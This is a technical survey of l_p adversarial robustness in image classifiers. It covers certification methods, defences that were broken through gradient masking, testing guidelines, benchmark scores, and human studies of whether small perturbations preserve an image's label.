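Computing l_p robustness is NP-hard in general. This means that a fast method that worked for every network would also solve many famous problems for which nobody knows a fast method. One of these is satisfiability. It starts from m clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Any such puzzle can be turned into a question about an l_∞ ball:

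1. Give the network one input value per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Put the starting point at 0.5 everywhere and set ε to 0.5, so that the ball contains every possible assignment.
2. For each clause, add up its terms, using 1 − C for "not C", and cap the total at 1. ReLU units can do this.
3. For each input value, compute the distance to the nearer of 0 and 1. ReLU units can do this too.
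4. Let the score be the sum of the clause totals minus m times the sum of the distances.
5. Let the network change its label when the score exceeds m − ½.

Rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the score. It reduces each of the m clause totals by at most the sum of the distances the inputs move, which lowers the score by at most m times that sum. Rounding also removes the penalty, which raises the score by exactly m times that sum. So some true-or-false assignment has the highest score in the ball. That score is m if all the clauses can be true together and at most m − 1 if they cannot. The network therefore has an adversarial example in this ball exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

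The NP-hardness of verification is a worst-case result, so trained networks may be easier to verify. Verifiers depend on this, and some training methods are designed to produce networks that are easy to verify.

### Certification by interval bounds

The simplest way to certify an image is to track the range of every number in the network. Take two input values, a and b, both 0.5 at the starting point, and a network that is correct as long as this score is positive:

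$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) - 0.7$$

With an l_∞ budget of 0.05, a and b lie between 0.45 and 0.55. The first ReLU is then at least 0.9 and the second at most 0.1. So s is at least 0.1, which proves the network correct at every point in the ball.

With a budget of 0.1, the network is still correct everywhere in the larger ball, but the same calculation gives 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.1, which doesn't prove it. The first ReLU reaches 0.8 only when a and b are both 0.4, and the second reaches 0.2 only when a is 0.6. Interval bounds combine these two extremes even though they cannot occur together. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

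A complete verifier would split the problem by the state of the second ReLU. If a is at least b, the score is 2b − 0.7. Otherwise it is a + b − 0.7. In both cases the score is at least 0.1 in the ball, so the verifier would certify the image. Each split can double the number of cases, which is why complete verification can take exponential time.

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) show how much the choice of training matters. They first trained a "teacher" network on adversarial examples. They then trained a "student" of the same design to match the teacher's probabilities even on adversarial examples, while keeping the interval bound on the student's loss low. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results for an l_∞ budget of 8/255 with those of SortNet, an earlier network of a special design.

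| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | not reported | 40.39% |

The student's robust accuracy on the test images is known to within a point, but achieving this lowered its clean accuracy by almost 20 points. The teacher's robust accuracy could be anywhere from about 0% to 42%. Its certified figure comes from only ten images, and the verifier could not settle any of them within 1,000 seconds each. Even if the verifier could certify 20% of all images, it would fail on ten in a row about one time in nine.

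Smaller budgets are much easier. At 2/255, the student's certified accuracy was 65.08% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 68.39%. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the two figures were 93.98% and 94.64%.

### Randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks

Randomised smoothing works with networks far too large for interval bounds, but it certifies a different classifier. To label an image, the program makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. No perturbation shorter than

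$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in the l_2 norm can then change the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.977, this radius is about 0.5, the usual l_2 budget on CIFAR-10. The proof works because a small perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The new cloud overlaps the old one so much that the winning label must keep more than half the votes. The program has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate holds with a chosen high probability, such as 99.9%.

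*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts randomized smoothing at hundreds to thousands of passes through the network per prediction, too many for real-time use. The method also suits l_2 much better than l_∞. An l_∞ ball of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10 extends to an l_2 distance of 1.74. To cover it with σ = 0.25, the classifier would have to assign the same label to all but about two in a trillion noisy copies. More noise would relax this requirement but make the images harder to recognise.

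Lipschitz networks such as SortNet avoid the repeated passes. Their design guarantees that a perturbation δ changes the outputs by at most L‖δ‖, for a known constant L. The image is certified if the top label's lead is too large for such a change to erase. This restriction on the design lowers clean accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues add a detector that refuses suspicious images and leave the classifier unchanged. A successful perturbation within the budget cannot move an image far past the decision boundary, so the detector refuses images on which the top label has only a small lead. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, their detectors refused every successful adversarial example tested, and their proof covered 62% to 82% of these. But at an l_2 budget of 0.5, one detector also refused 93.6% of unaltered images. Adversarial training of the classifier cut this false-alarm rate to 32.2%, which is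 still far too high for most uses.

### Gradient masking and the 18 weakened defences

Most defences come with no proof, so their robust accuracy is only as reliable as the attack that measured it. The measurement usually goes wrong because of gradient masking, in which the model still makes errors inside the ball but its gradients no longer lead an attack to them. Defensive distillation masked gradients by causing them to round to zero.

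Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and seven depended on masked gradients. The attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the budgets that the defences' own authors had chosen. Four examples:

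| Defence | Method | Accuracy reported under attack | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | compresses or rebuilds the image before classifying it | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
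| PixelDefend | moves the image towards more typical ones | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. A tiny change in the value usually doesn't change these digits, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues used the true encoding to compute the network's output, but replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide an attack over many steps. For defences that rebuild the image, they computed the gradient as if the rebuilding changed nothing, since its output closely resembles its input.

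Against a randomised defence, a gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next, so the attack averages gradients over many draws. Ten draws per step were enough to cut accuracy to 0% for a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. The paper that proposed random resizing had dismissed an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible".

The attack partially broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one an image generator can produce. The attack succeeded on 45% of MNIST images. The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget. The other kept 15% at half that budget, close to the originally reported figure.

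A year earlier, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner had defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Many of the original tests of these methods had used only weak attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method. Seven of the ten research groups had not released their code, even on request. By mid-2018, Gilmer and colleagues had counted 18 published defences found to be weaker than claimed: these ten, the seven from ICLR and one more.

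### Hardness inversion

In its own published tests, thermometer encoding had 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but 67% on adversarial examples made for another model, even though making those examples requires no knowledge of the defended model. This was a warning sign that Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion, in which a defence appears to do better against a strictly more powerful adversary.

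The model's true accuracy against a white-box adversary was at most 67%, because that adversary can always ignore its extra knowledge and submit the same transferred images. The measured 80% showed only that the white-box attack was failing. Similarly, if accuracy is higher against an untargeted attack than a targeted one, the untargeted attack is failing, because every image that reaches a chosen wrong label is also an untargeted success.

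Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers had begun to treat the absence of these signs as proof of sound gradients. They argue that the list cannot be a conclusive test because it does not describe every case of masking. They are right, since there would be no inversion if every attack failed equally badly against a defence.

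### Rules for testing a defence

Most of the long checklist in the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues follows from the principle that whoever proposes a defence should try as hard as possible to break it. This requires an adaptive attack, which is one designed for that defence. Existing attacks with their default settings are not enough, because other researchers tuned them against other defences.

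Tests should assume that the adversary knows how the defence works, a rule known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs' principle. The defence may still have a secret, like a cipher's key, if the secret is easy to replace and impossible to work out from the model's outputs. Fresh random numbers for each image meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an adversary could find it by subtraction.

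Attackers who want to refute a robustness claim must also stay within the perturbation limit it specifies. If a defence is claimed to be robust to l_2 perturbations of up to 1.5, an l_∞ attack that exceeds this l_2 limit may be useful research, but it does not refute the claim.

The guide adds several checks to the five signs above:

- Double the number of attack steps. If more images break, the attack had not finished.
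- Fix the randomness of a random defence. If the attack still fails, the attack is probably faulty.
- Remove the parts of the defence that are supposed to provide robustness. If the attack still fails, some other part is getting in its way.
- Compare the results with known limits. On MNIST, the typical digit is less than 9 away in l_2 distance from an image with a different label, so no model can have a typical robust distance above that.
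- Combine attacks image by image. If one attack breaks images 1 to 30 and another breaks images 21 to 50, each alone leaves 70 out of 100, but robust accuracy is at most 50%.

Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically. A useless defence could pass every check, and some of the strongest defences known at the time did not meet them all. They also estimate that for every ten papers proposing defences, only one re-tests earlier ones.

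By 2020, nearly every new defence came with an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Even so, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen recent defences they tested from leading conferences, without needing new techniques. Many of the researchers who proposed these defences had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

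Their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced. Complicated defences often depend on one or two components, so an attack can target those and ignore the rest. An attack's loss function should also be consistent, meaning that a higher loss always indicates a stronger attack. Cross-entropy does not have this property.

Against detectors, they often chose an ordinary image of another class and altered the attacked image until the network's internal values for the two matched. A detector that examines those values then gets much the same input as it would from an ordinary image. For defences whose loss is hard to differentiate, they recommend also trying attacks that use only the model's outputs. One such defence sets all but the largest values in each layer to zero, which makes the output jump when the image changes slightly.

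They also found that adding a new defence to adversarial training often made the model less robust than adversarial training alone. For example, thermometer encoding's designers trained against a weak attack that could not get around the encoding, so their model kept 30% accuracy under attack, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. AutoAttack, released the same year, is an automatic test, and how reliable its figures are depends on the kind of model. They have held up well for ordinary adversarially trained networks, but a defence with unusual components still needs testing with adaptive attacks, even if it gets a high AutoAttack score.

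Recent work has made this testing faster, for example through single attacks that nearly match AutoAttack, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. Adversarial training has withstood these attacks, but it scales poorly to large models, it lowers clean accuracy, and its robustness does not carry over to other kinds of attack.

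### Current scores

Bunzel measured that loss of clean accuracy in July 2026 for all 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards. The table shows the most robust model on each leaderboard, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

| Leaderboard | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary model's clean accuracy | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.60% | 99.50% | 5.9 |
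| CIFAR-10, l_2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, l_∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% | 21.0 |
| ImageNet, l_∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% | 12.2 |

On CIFAR-10 under l_∞, a robust accuracy of 75.28% is a large improvement on the 44.04% that the network from Mądry's group kept under AutoAttack. At least 24.72% of test images still have an error within 8/255. The 75.28% is also far above the best certified figure, which is about 40% and comes from a different network.

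All four models use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training. The newest model on RobustBench also dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may understate what is now possible. The highest achievable robust accuracy may be below 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites a scaling study in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fool people too.

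The losses in the table depend on which ordinary model is used for comparison. The best ordinary models often have better designs or more training data, so part of the gap is not due to robustness. Averaged over all the robust models, the loss on CIFAR-10 under l_∞ is 12.0 points against the best ordinary model but 7.6 against an ordinary model of the same design. On ImageNet, the averages are 17.9 and 8.5. The same-design figures are better estimates of the loss caused by robust training, although for about half the models Bunzel used a similar design because nobody had published a result for the exact one.

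Whether robustness is worth the loss of accuracy on unaltered images depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets 99.5% of unaltered images right and none of the attacked ones. The best robust model makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 7% of inputs are attacks within the l_∞ budget. On ImageNet, the same calculation gives about 16%.

### Worst-case and probabilistic robustness

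Robust accuracy counts an image as broken if there is a single error anywhere in its ball, however rare. Probabilistic robustness measures how rare the errors are. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define it for one image as

$$\mathrm{PR}(x, \epsilon) = \Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big]$$

where δ is a random perturbation within the budget, drawn from a chosen distribution such as uniform noise. If one perturbation in a million causes an error, the image's probabilistic robustness is 99.9999%, but it contributes nothing to robust accuracy.

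The two measures require different tests. Sampling can estimate a probability without using gradients, which a defence might mask. If a million random perturbations cause no error, the error rate is probably below three in a million. But sampling is a poor way to look for a worst case. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An adversary who can follow the gradient may find that failure in a few steps.

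Probabilistic robustness is the better measure when perturbations come from a source such as sensor noise, provided the chosen distribution resembles the real one. It cannot replace robust accuracy when someone is searching for errors.

PRBench compares 13 training methods on both measures, using 229 models and seven datasets. In most cases, adversarial training improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose, even though it targets the worst case. The specialised methods kept more clean accuracy, and their results carried over better from training images to new ones, but they protected less against attacks. A recent hybrid method combines the strengths of both, but it trains more slowly. It trains on adversarial examples from the largest regions of error in each ball.

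## Whether inputs inside the ball keep their label and their appearance

An attack or a proof can settle what a classifier answers inside the ball, but not what the right answer is. The definition copies the starting point's label y to every image in the ball and counts any other answer as an error. This is sound only under the *same-label assumption*:

$$c(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)$$

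Here c(x′) is the true label of x′, which for pictures is the label people would give it. Many papers also make a *same-appearance assumption*, that a person could not tell x′ from x. The definition requires only that they have the same label, which is a weaker condition, since a 3 covered in visible grey specks is still a 3. Appearance matters when the adversary has to avoid notice. Gilmer and colleagues complain that many papers assume this need without argument, even though the newer perturbations are usually large enough to see.

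Under both assumptions, an image inside the ball keeps the original's label and appearance. The definition does not require the converse, that every image outside the ball differs in label or appearance, but anyone who treats robustness inside the ball as robustness to all harmless changes is assuming it.

### Where the budgets came from

Goodfellow and colleagues originally justified the bound by arguing that a classifier should not respond to changes too small for the camera or the image file to record. Within that limit, an input cannot lose its label or its appearance. If every value moves by less than half of the 1/255 step between 8-bit values, saving the image rounds every value back, so the ball contains only one picture that an 8-bit file can store.

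The usual budgets far exceed the precision of stored pixel values. At 8/255, each value can take up to 17 stored levels, so the ball around a CIFAR-10 image contains up to about 10^3,780 different files. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) calls the precision argument reasonable but arbitrary even in its original form, because how large a change looks also depends on how many pixels it affects.

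For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues relied on the fact that nearly every pixel is either ink or blank. If a digit is purely black and white, rounding each pixel to the nearer of 0 and 1 recovers it exactly for any budget below 0.5. At 0.3, for example, a blank pixel can rise to at most 0.3 and an inked pixel can fall no lower than 0.7. But people don't round pixels, and they see a grey stroke as a stroke. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows a 1 and a 4 that look completely different but become the same image after rounding.

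Goodfellow later defended l_∞ as better than the other norms for copying labels. He compared MNIST digits with different labels, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. One 7 and one 9 were only 3.21 apart in l_2. Changing every pixel of a digit by 0.3 moves it 8.4 in l_2, yet people can usually still read it. So in l_2 the 9 is closer to the 7 than a noisy copy of the same 7 is. In l_∞ the noisy copy is closer, because it is only 0.3 from the 7, while the 9 differs from the 7 by 0.996 in at least one pixel. However, this comparison covers only digits that people wrote, and an adversary can also use images that lie between two of them.

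Later papers mostly took their norms from earlier ones. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found 27, each with more than 100 citations, that used l_p norms of the pixel changes in attacks. Half of the 27 used them because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and the rest gave no reason.

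### Asking people what they see

The most direct way to test whether a small l_p distance preserves an image's label is to ask people to label altered images. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter did this in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018), with 399 people in three online studies, one for each norm. Each person labeled 25 images, choosing from ten labels. The images were unaltered, altered to fool only a network, or altered by a similar amount to fool people as well. The networks were the two adversarially trained ones from Mądry's group.

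A member of the team edited digits by hand to fool people under l_0, while watching the network's output. Under l_2 and l_∞, an attack program also lowered the image's structural similarity (a standard measure of image quality) to the original. The program raised that similarity for images meant to fool only the network.

| Study | Size of change | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered to fool the network | Accuracy, altered to fool people too |
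|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_0, MNIST | under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l_2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l_∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The clearest result is for l_0, where changing about 35 of 784 pixels was enough to make people read a different digit. They were nearly as confident as with unaltered digits (4.19 on a five-point scale, against a high of 4.47 in the other groups). On CIFAR-10, confidence fell to about 3, so many of those images had probably become hard to recognise rather than turned into something else.

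The CIFAR-10 budgets were also large. An l_2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual budget, and 0.1 is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues took 0.1 from a 2014 experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, who had applied it to preprocessed data, so it may not be the same size of change in both studies. Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds. Their study therefore refutes the same-label assumption for l_0 on MNIST but doesn't settle whether it holds for the budgets now used on CIFAR-10.

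### Changing the digit without changing the answer

Jacobsen and colleagues turned the usual attack around. They looked for small perturbations that change the true label while the model keeps its old answer, and called the results invariance-based adversarial examples. The model's fault in these cases is that it ignores a change that matters. Their method needs no access to any model:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and collect the training digits with other labels.
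2. Rotate, shift, slant and resize those digits slightly, and find the version closest to the 8, which might be a 3.
3. Under l_0, group the differing pixels into clusters and copy only the clusters needed to turn the 8 into a 3. Under l_∞, move every pixel towards the 3 as far as the budget allows.

Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to a larger l_∞ budget. It also added digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand in a pixel editor that enforced the budget. An alteration counted as successful when at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on a new label.

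| Perturbation | Made by | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| l_0, about 26 pixels | program | 55% |
| l_∞, 0.3 | program | 21% |
| l_∞, 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| l_∞, 0.4 | program | 37% |
| l_∞, 0.4 | hand | 88% |

The figures of 55% and 21% may be slightly too high, since the text of the 2019 paper gives 48 and 14 digits out of 100 for the same two attacks. For l_0, 34 digits kept their old label and people could not agree on another 18, which leaves 48. The higher figures may include digits for which the new label was merely the most common answer.

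The jump from 26% to 88% probably comes from contrast. At a budget of 0.3, an editor can draw new strokes at brightness 0.3 and fade the old ones to 0.7, so the old digit is still more than twice as bright. At 0.4, the new strokes reach 0.4 and the old ones fade to 0.6, so a person can easily read the new shape as the digit.

Tramèr and colleagues then checked which label the models gave to the altered digits that had fooled people. At 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new human label 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at that budget never did. This gap depends partly on which undefended network is used, because the one in the 2019 paper also scored 0%. Better evidence comes from networks that differed only in their training budget, which agreed with people less often as the budget grew. On digits altered by 0.3 or more, even a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an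 undefended one, though its training had not covered changes that large.

One MNIST network had a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by the program, it gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected of such a robust network. But it agreed with people on only 63%, because people gave 37% of the altered digits a different label from the original. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof behind the certified accuracy is correct, but it is about the original label, which is no longer right for many images in the ball.

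### Why a constant answer on too large a ball is an error

Let x be an image with label y, and let x₂ be the nearest image to x that people would label differently, at distance ε*(x). If the budget ε is larger than ε*(x), then x₂ is in the ball, and no training method can produce a model that is both correct at x₂ and robust at x. A model that answers y everywhere in the ball is wrong at x₂, while a model that labels x₂ correctly has an "adversarial example" there by the ε-bounded definition, so x is scored as a failure.

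A perfect classifier would therefore score less than 100% robust accuracy on any dataset where some balls are too large. The digits altered by hand suggest that, on similar digits, it would score at most about 12% at 0.4, far below the certified network's 87%, and at most about 74% at 0.3, the usual MNIST budget. These limits are rough because they come from only 50 digits, but certified accuracies of about 94% at 0.3 are almost certainly too high for a model that agrees with people.

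A model can reach such scores because the test never includes images like x₂. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so balls around digits with different labels can be large without overlapping, and a model can assign one label throughout each ball. It can also rely on features that are predictive only in this dataset. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. That count should be a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is fairly informative, and it remains so under l_∞ noise of 0.4. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made the networks' labels match people's more often, though the networks trained with large ε still did worse than an undefended network.

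Choosing another distance doesn't easily solve the problem either. Suppose that, under some distance, every image were closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label. A classifier could then label every image correctly by storing one example of each label and choosing the example nearest to the image. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier.

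With an ordinary norm, shrinking the ball until ε is at most ε*(x) may exclude images that people still label y. Robustness inside the ball does not prevent the model from misclassifying those images.

### CIFAR-10 at the usual budget

MNIST budgets are unusually large, so CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is the more important test. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the scaling study that predicted a ceiling of about 90% for robust accuracy. Their best network kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and got 2,629 attacked test images wrong. Three members of the research team labelled all of these attacked images and rated their confidence as high or low, and GPT-4 labelled the images too. The three people later labelled the unaltered versions.

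Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For about 280 of these (39%), most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network, and the images clearly seemed to show the wrong kind of object. The rest showed nothing recognisable.

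If people would correctly label the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling that the scaling laws predicted from network results alone. Some of the human errors have nothing to do with the attack, because CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and the images that fool a strong network tend to be difficult. The averages imply that the three people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions.

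At the usual budget, the same-label assumption fails for at least a few per cent of CIFAR-10 images. About 3% of the test images turned into something else and another 4% became unreadable. The true share of balls containing such images may be higher, because AutoAttack was used to fool a network, not people. The exact figure of 727 is uncertain, however, because the images were judged by only three colleagues, who knew what the study was about.

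Larger budgets clearly allow changes that alter an image's true label. Tramèr and colleagues point to defences that aimed for robustness at 32/255 on CIFAR-10, even though other researchers had shown that changes of that size can turn one class into another. On ImageNet, a patterned change of 16/255, four times the usual budget, can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet label.

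### When people notice a change

Sen and colleagues tested the assumption that inputs inside the ball look the same as the original. They resized photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat to 299 by 299 pixels and prepared ten kinds of perturbation for each. Participants pressed a key to strengthen the perturbation one step at a time and stopped when the picture first looked different from the original, which they could go back to for comparison. Of the 68 people recruited, 42 passed the attention checks.

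If some l_p norm matched perception, every just-noticeable change to one photograph would have the same size in that norm. Sen and colleagues found a way to test every p at once. They compared two perturbations that each moved 288 red values by the same amount a. The norm of either one is

$$\|\delta\|_p = a \cdot 288^{1/p}$$

so for any p, people should notice both at the same a. On the cat, the typical participant noticed randomly scattered changes when a reached 62 (on the 0-to-255 scale) and changes around the eyes when it reached 37. No choice of p can explain the difference, because a norm ignores where the changes are.

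Whether people notice a change also depends on its pattern. On the macaw photograph, they noticed a PGD perturbation at an l_2 length of about 1,049 on the same scale, or a root-mean-square change of about two steps per value. When the program instead moved every value towards mid-grey, they noticed only at a length of about 4,402, or 8.5 steps per value. Attacks on ImageNet are usually allowed to change each value by up to four steps, so at least on this photograph, that budget allows PGD patterns that a careful viewer can see. Someone who has never seen the original would find them harder to spot.

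None of the measures tested fitted people's answers well, including structural similarity and distances between a network's internal values. The l_3 norm fitted them best.

### Images that are far apart but look alike

Closeness is not necessary for two images to look alike, either. Shifting an image of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, so each value changes by the maximum amount, 1. For an image of CIFAR-10 size, the l_2 distance is √3072, about 55, and no two valid images can be farther apart. A person still sees the same stripes in both. A blank grey image is only half as far from the original, in both l_2 and l_∞.

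Real photographs show the same effect, but less extremely. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 pictures, a dog and a horse, that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted to fool a network. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the l_2 distance was at least 15.83, and the largest change was at least 0.87. These distances are about 30 times the usual budgets. Enlarging the ball to include such pictures would not help, because it would then include pictures of nearly everything else. For the stripes, the ball would have to contain every valid image.

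Images at equal distances can also look very different from one another. Wang and Bovik altered copies of one photograph so that all were about equally far from it in l_2. The copy with stretched contrast looks fine, while the blurred and heavily compressed copies look badly damaged. Tramèr and colleagues made a similar comparison for labels. They replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, an l_2 change of 19, and compared the result with a copy of the photograph containing random noise of the same length, which is hard to see. A model that gives the same output after every change of length 19 misses the pineapple, while one whose output changes each time also responds to the noise. This problem arises wherever the object is small, because covering it changes few pixels.

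### Robust models far from the ball

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether networks trained to be robust inside the ball also classify images outside it more as people do. They used four ImageNet networks trained on adversarial examples at the usual budget of 4/255. For each pair of networks, they searched for pictures that the two networks confidently labeled differently, such as "lion" and "race car". They searched by varying the inputs of BigGAN, an image-generating network, so the pictures contained object-like shapes rather than noise. Sixty people each chose between the two labels for 168 of the 1,008 pictures, so ten people judged each picture.

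The four networks agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four networks had to average 50% by design, because the two networks being compared always disagree and exactly one of them matches each human answer. The informative result is that no network scored much higher than the others. If one had drawn the boundaries between objects where people do, it would have scored around 86% and its opponents much less.

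Results are easier to interpret for networks that the search had not targeted. Each of the same four networks was tested on pictures made to divide the other three, and their agreement with people ranged from 64.6% to 72.0%. Another 17 robust networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among those 17, networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often, though a weak link would be hard to detect with so few networks.

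This study cannot show that either assumption fails inside the ball, because the pictures were not small changes to labelled photographs. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge this and stress that they did not find a failure of norm-bounded robustness. Training on a ball around each image controls the network's outputs close to the training images but does not directly constrain them elsewhere. People can still recognise pictures far from all those balls, but high robust accuracy is a poor guide to how the network will classify them.

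In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues reached a related conclusion from the networks' side. The images that a network confidently gives one label vary in far more dimensions than natural images of that class. They call this gap "exponential misalignment", because the volume of a set usually grows exponentially with its dimension. To explore these sets, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was 90% confident of a label. They then estimated the dimension from how the resulting images varied:

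$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where λⱼ is the variance along the jth independent direction. If the images vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, d_PR is 3.

The most robust CIFAR-10 networks had a d_PR of about 250, compared with about 3,060 for an ordinary network, but this was still far above the figure for natural images. Most of the images that the networks confidently labelled looked like noise to people. Recognisable horses, dogs and deer appeared only in the most robust networks, and only for labels whose sets had unusually few dimensions. The problem also occurs with larger images and free-text labels. CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text, had sets of more than 135,000 dimensions out of 150,528, even for a line of gibberish.

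Salvatore and colleagues used a simplified model, in which each set is a random ellipsoid, to check their idea that such large sets lie close to every image. In this model, the average squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 when the set has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072. A squared distance of 50 is an l_2 distance of about 7, or fourteen times the usual epsilon. In the real networks they measured, the distance fell towards zero as the dimension rose, so the simplified model explains the direction of the effect but not its size.

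The two papers disagree less than they seem to about whether robustness makes networks more human-like. Salvatore and colleagues compared networks with robust accuracies from 0% to about 74% and found a clear trend, while Reznik and colleagues compared only networks near the top of a leaderboard. Robust training may well make networks more human-like at first but stop helping over the last few points of robust accuracy.

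### A small enough ball

These results are compatible with using a small enough ball as a test. If every image in the ball keeps its label, any other answer inside it is an error, and a model that agrees with people everywhere must pass. Passing is therefore necessary for human-like robustness, but it isn't sufficient, because a model can pass and still fail on images outside the ball that people recognise. Jacobsen and colleagues still called l_p robustness a useful benchmark task after showing that the assumption of a constant label inside the ball fails on MNIST.

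It is harder to say how small the radius must be, because the safe radius differs from image to image. Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of digits much easier to turn into each other than others. Sharif and colleagues suggest a separate budget for every image, but this would need an automatic way to set the budget or a person to check each image. Bartoldson and colleagues kept the budget and dropped the 727 invalid images from the test set. This raised their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and people's estimated robust accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. But they identified those images from attacks on a single network, and an attack on another network could make different images unreadable.

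Tramèr and colleagues found that training for robustness even at cautious budgets made networks insensitive to some changes that matter, and they suggest that pursuing l_p robustness may be a futile way to resist adversarial examples in general. That is a good reason not to make l_p robustness the only goal of training, but a model that fails at a tiny budget is still flawed. Carlini and Wagner showed that ordinary ImageNet networks fail when pixel values change by about one step on the 8-bit scale.

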